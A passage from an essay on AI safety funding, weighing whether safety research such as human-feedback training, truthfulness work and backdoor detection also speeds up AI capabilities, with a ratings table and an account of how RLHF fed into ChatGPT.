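A safety grant can do harm if the research also makes AI more capable and brings dangerous systems closer. Hendrycks therefore wanted safety researchers to avoid improving general capabilities, and to measure whether their work had improved them. This is difficult because many safety scores rise when a model becomes more capable. Among image models, for example, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. Even if that trend continued to perfect accuracy, a model would rank a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal image only about 88 per cent of the time. To improve safety in particular,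 a researcher has to raise the safety score by more than the gain in capability would predict.

The table gives ratings from the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, where three is the highest score. A high score for neglect means few people were working on the area in 2022.

| Area | Importance | Neglect | Tractability | Expected effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Little or none for images; adversarial training lowers accuracy |
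| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Little, especially if the model itself stays fixed |
| Finding hidden backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 | Unlikely |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 1 | None so far |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Avoidable if kept separate from accuracy |
| Making models averse to power | 3 | 3 | 2 | Lowers them by default |

By this test, the robustness grants that seemed hardest to justify as alignment research look rather safe. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call looks riskier, because most of its named recipients worked on truthful AI or human feedback. Hendrycks points out that a truthful model must be accurate as well as honest, so training for truthfulness partly means making the model know more. He also warns that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences can make it more capable. The projects whose goals were furthest from mainstream machine learning were therefore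 not always the least useful for building products.

*What just happened?* (2026), by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the strongest historical case for this worry. People concerned about alignment did much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, hoping it would be a step toward supervising very capable systems. OpenAI used the technique to train InstructGPT, and human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and investment in AI rose sharply.

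John Schulman, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, also worked on WebGPT, which let a language model search the internet. The former researcher remembers him defending it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up might be more honest. By the same account, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. The former researcher finds this hard to believe, given how strongly people preferred the smaller model. No one can test the claim, so the size of the effect will stay uncertain. The former researcher also does not claim with confidence that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and objects more to people who produced the opposite of what they said they wanted.

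These events took place inside companies that could train and sell very large models. A professor with a few students and a two-year grant is much less likely to start a commercial race, although she usually publishes her methods and any company can use them. The greatest risk for academic grants may be in scalable oversight. *What just happened?* predicts that most such research will be good enough to produce valuable training data for current models but not to supervise much more capable ones. If so, companies would get most of the benefit. NSF's rule against gains in safety that come mainly from better performance would have stopped only part of this, and people disputed how much.

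A ban on every side effect would go too far, because even pure safety research can speed up deployment by making a model more trusted and therefore easier to sell. Hendrycks considers that effect very small compared with the effect of direct work on capabilities. This seems right for a backdoor detector but less convincing for research that makes a chatbot follow instructions, since that ability is much of what customers pay for.

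### Facts and priorities

Hendrycks and Wentworth both want to prevent AI from destroying humanity. They disagree almost entirely about facts, namely whether methods developed on current models will still work on much stronger ones, and whether anyone can make progress on the hardest problems without experimenting on current ones. Soares's "sharp left turn" is also a factual prediction, although researchers may not be able to test it safely.

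The dispute with the critics of existential-risk funding is more about priorities. A critic could agree with Hendrycks about what an anomaly detector does and still prefer to spend the money on checking the software that courts use now. That choice depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which is a question of fact. But two people who both put the chance at 5 per cent might still disagree about how much a funder owes to people it could help this year.

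Arguments about capabilities mix questions of fact and value. How much a paper speeds up AI is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Whether the speedup is bad depends on what people hope to get from AI and how much danger they will accept for it. Someone waiting for a new drug and someone who fears extinction could agree that a paper had brought powerful AI a month closer but disagree about whether that was bad.
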